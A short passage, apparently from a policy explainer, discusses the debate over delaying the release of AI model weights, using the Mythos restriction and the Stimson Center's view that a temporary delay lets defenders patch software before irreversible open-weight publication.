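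The two sides disagree less about short delays. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, so that companies could repair their software first. A developer of an open-weight model could do the same by giving defenders access for a few months before publishing the weights. The developer would lose customers by waiting, and the delay would protect only those who used the time to fix their systems. But unlike a delay, publishing the weights too early cannot be undone.
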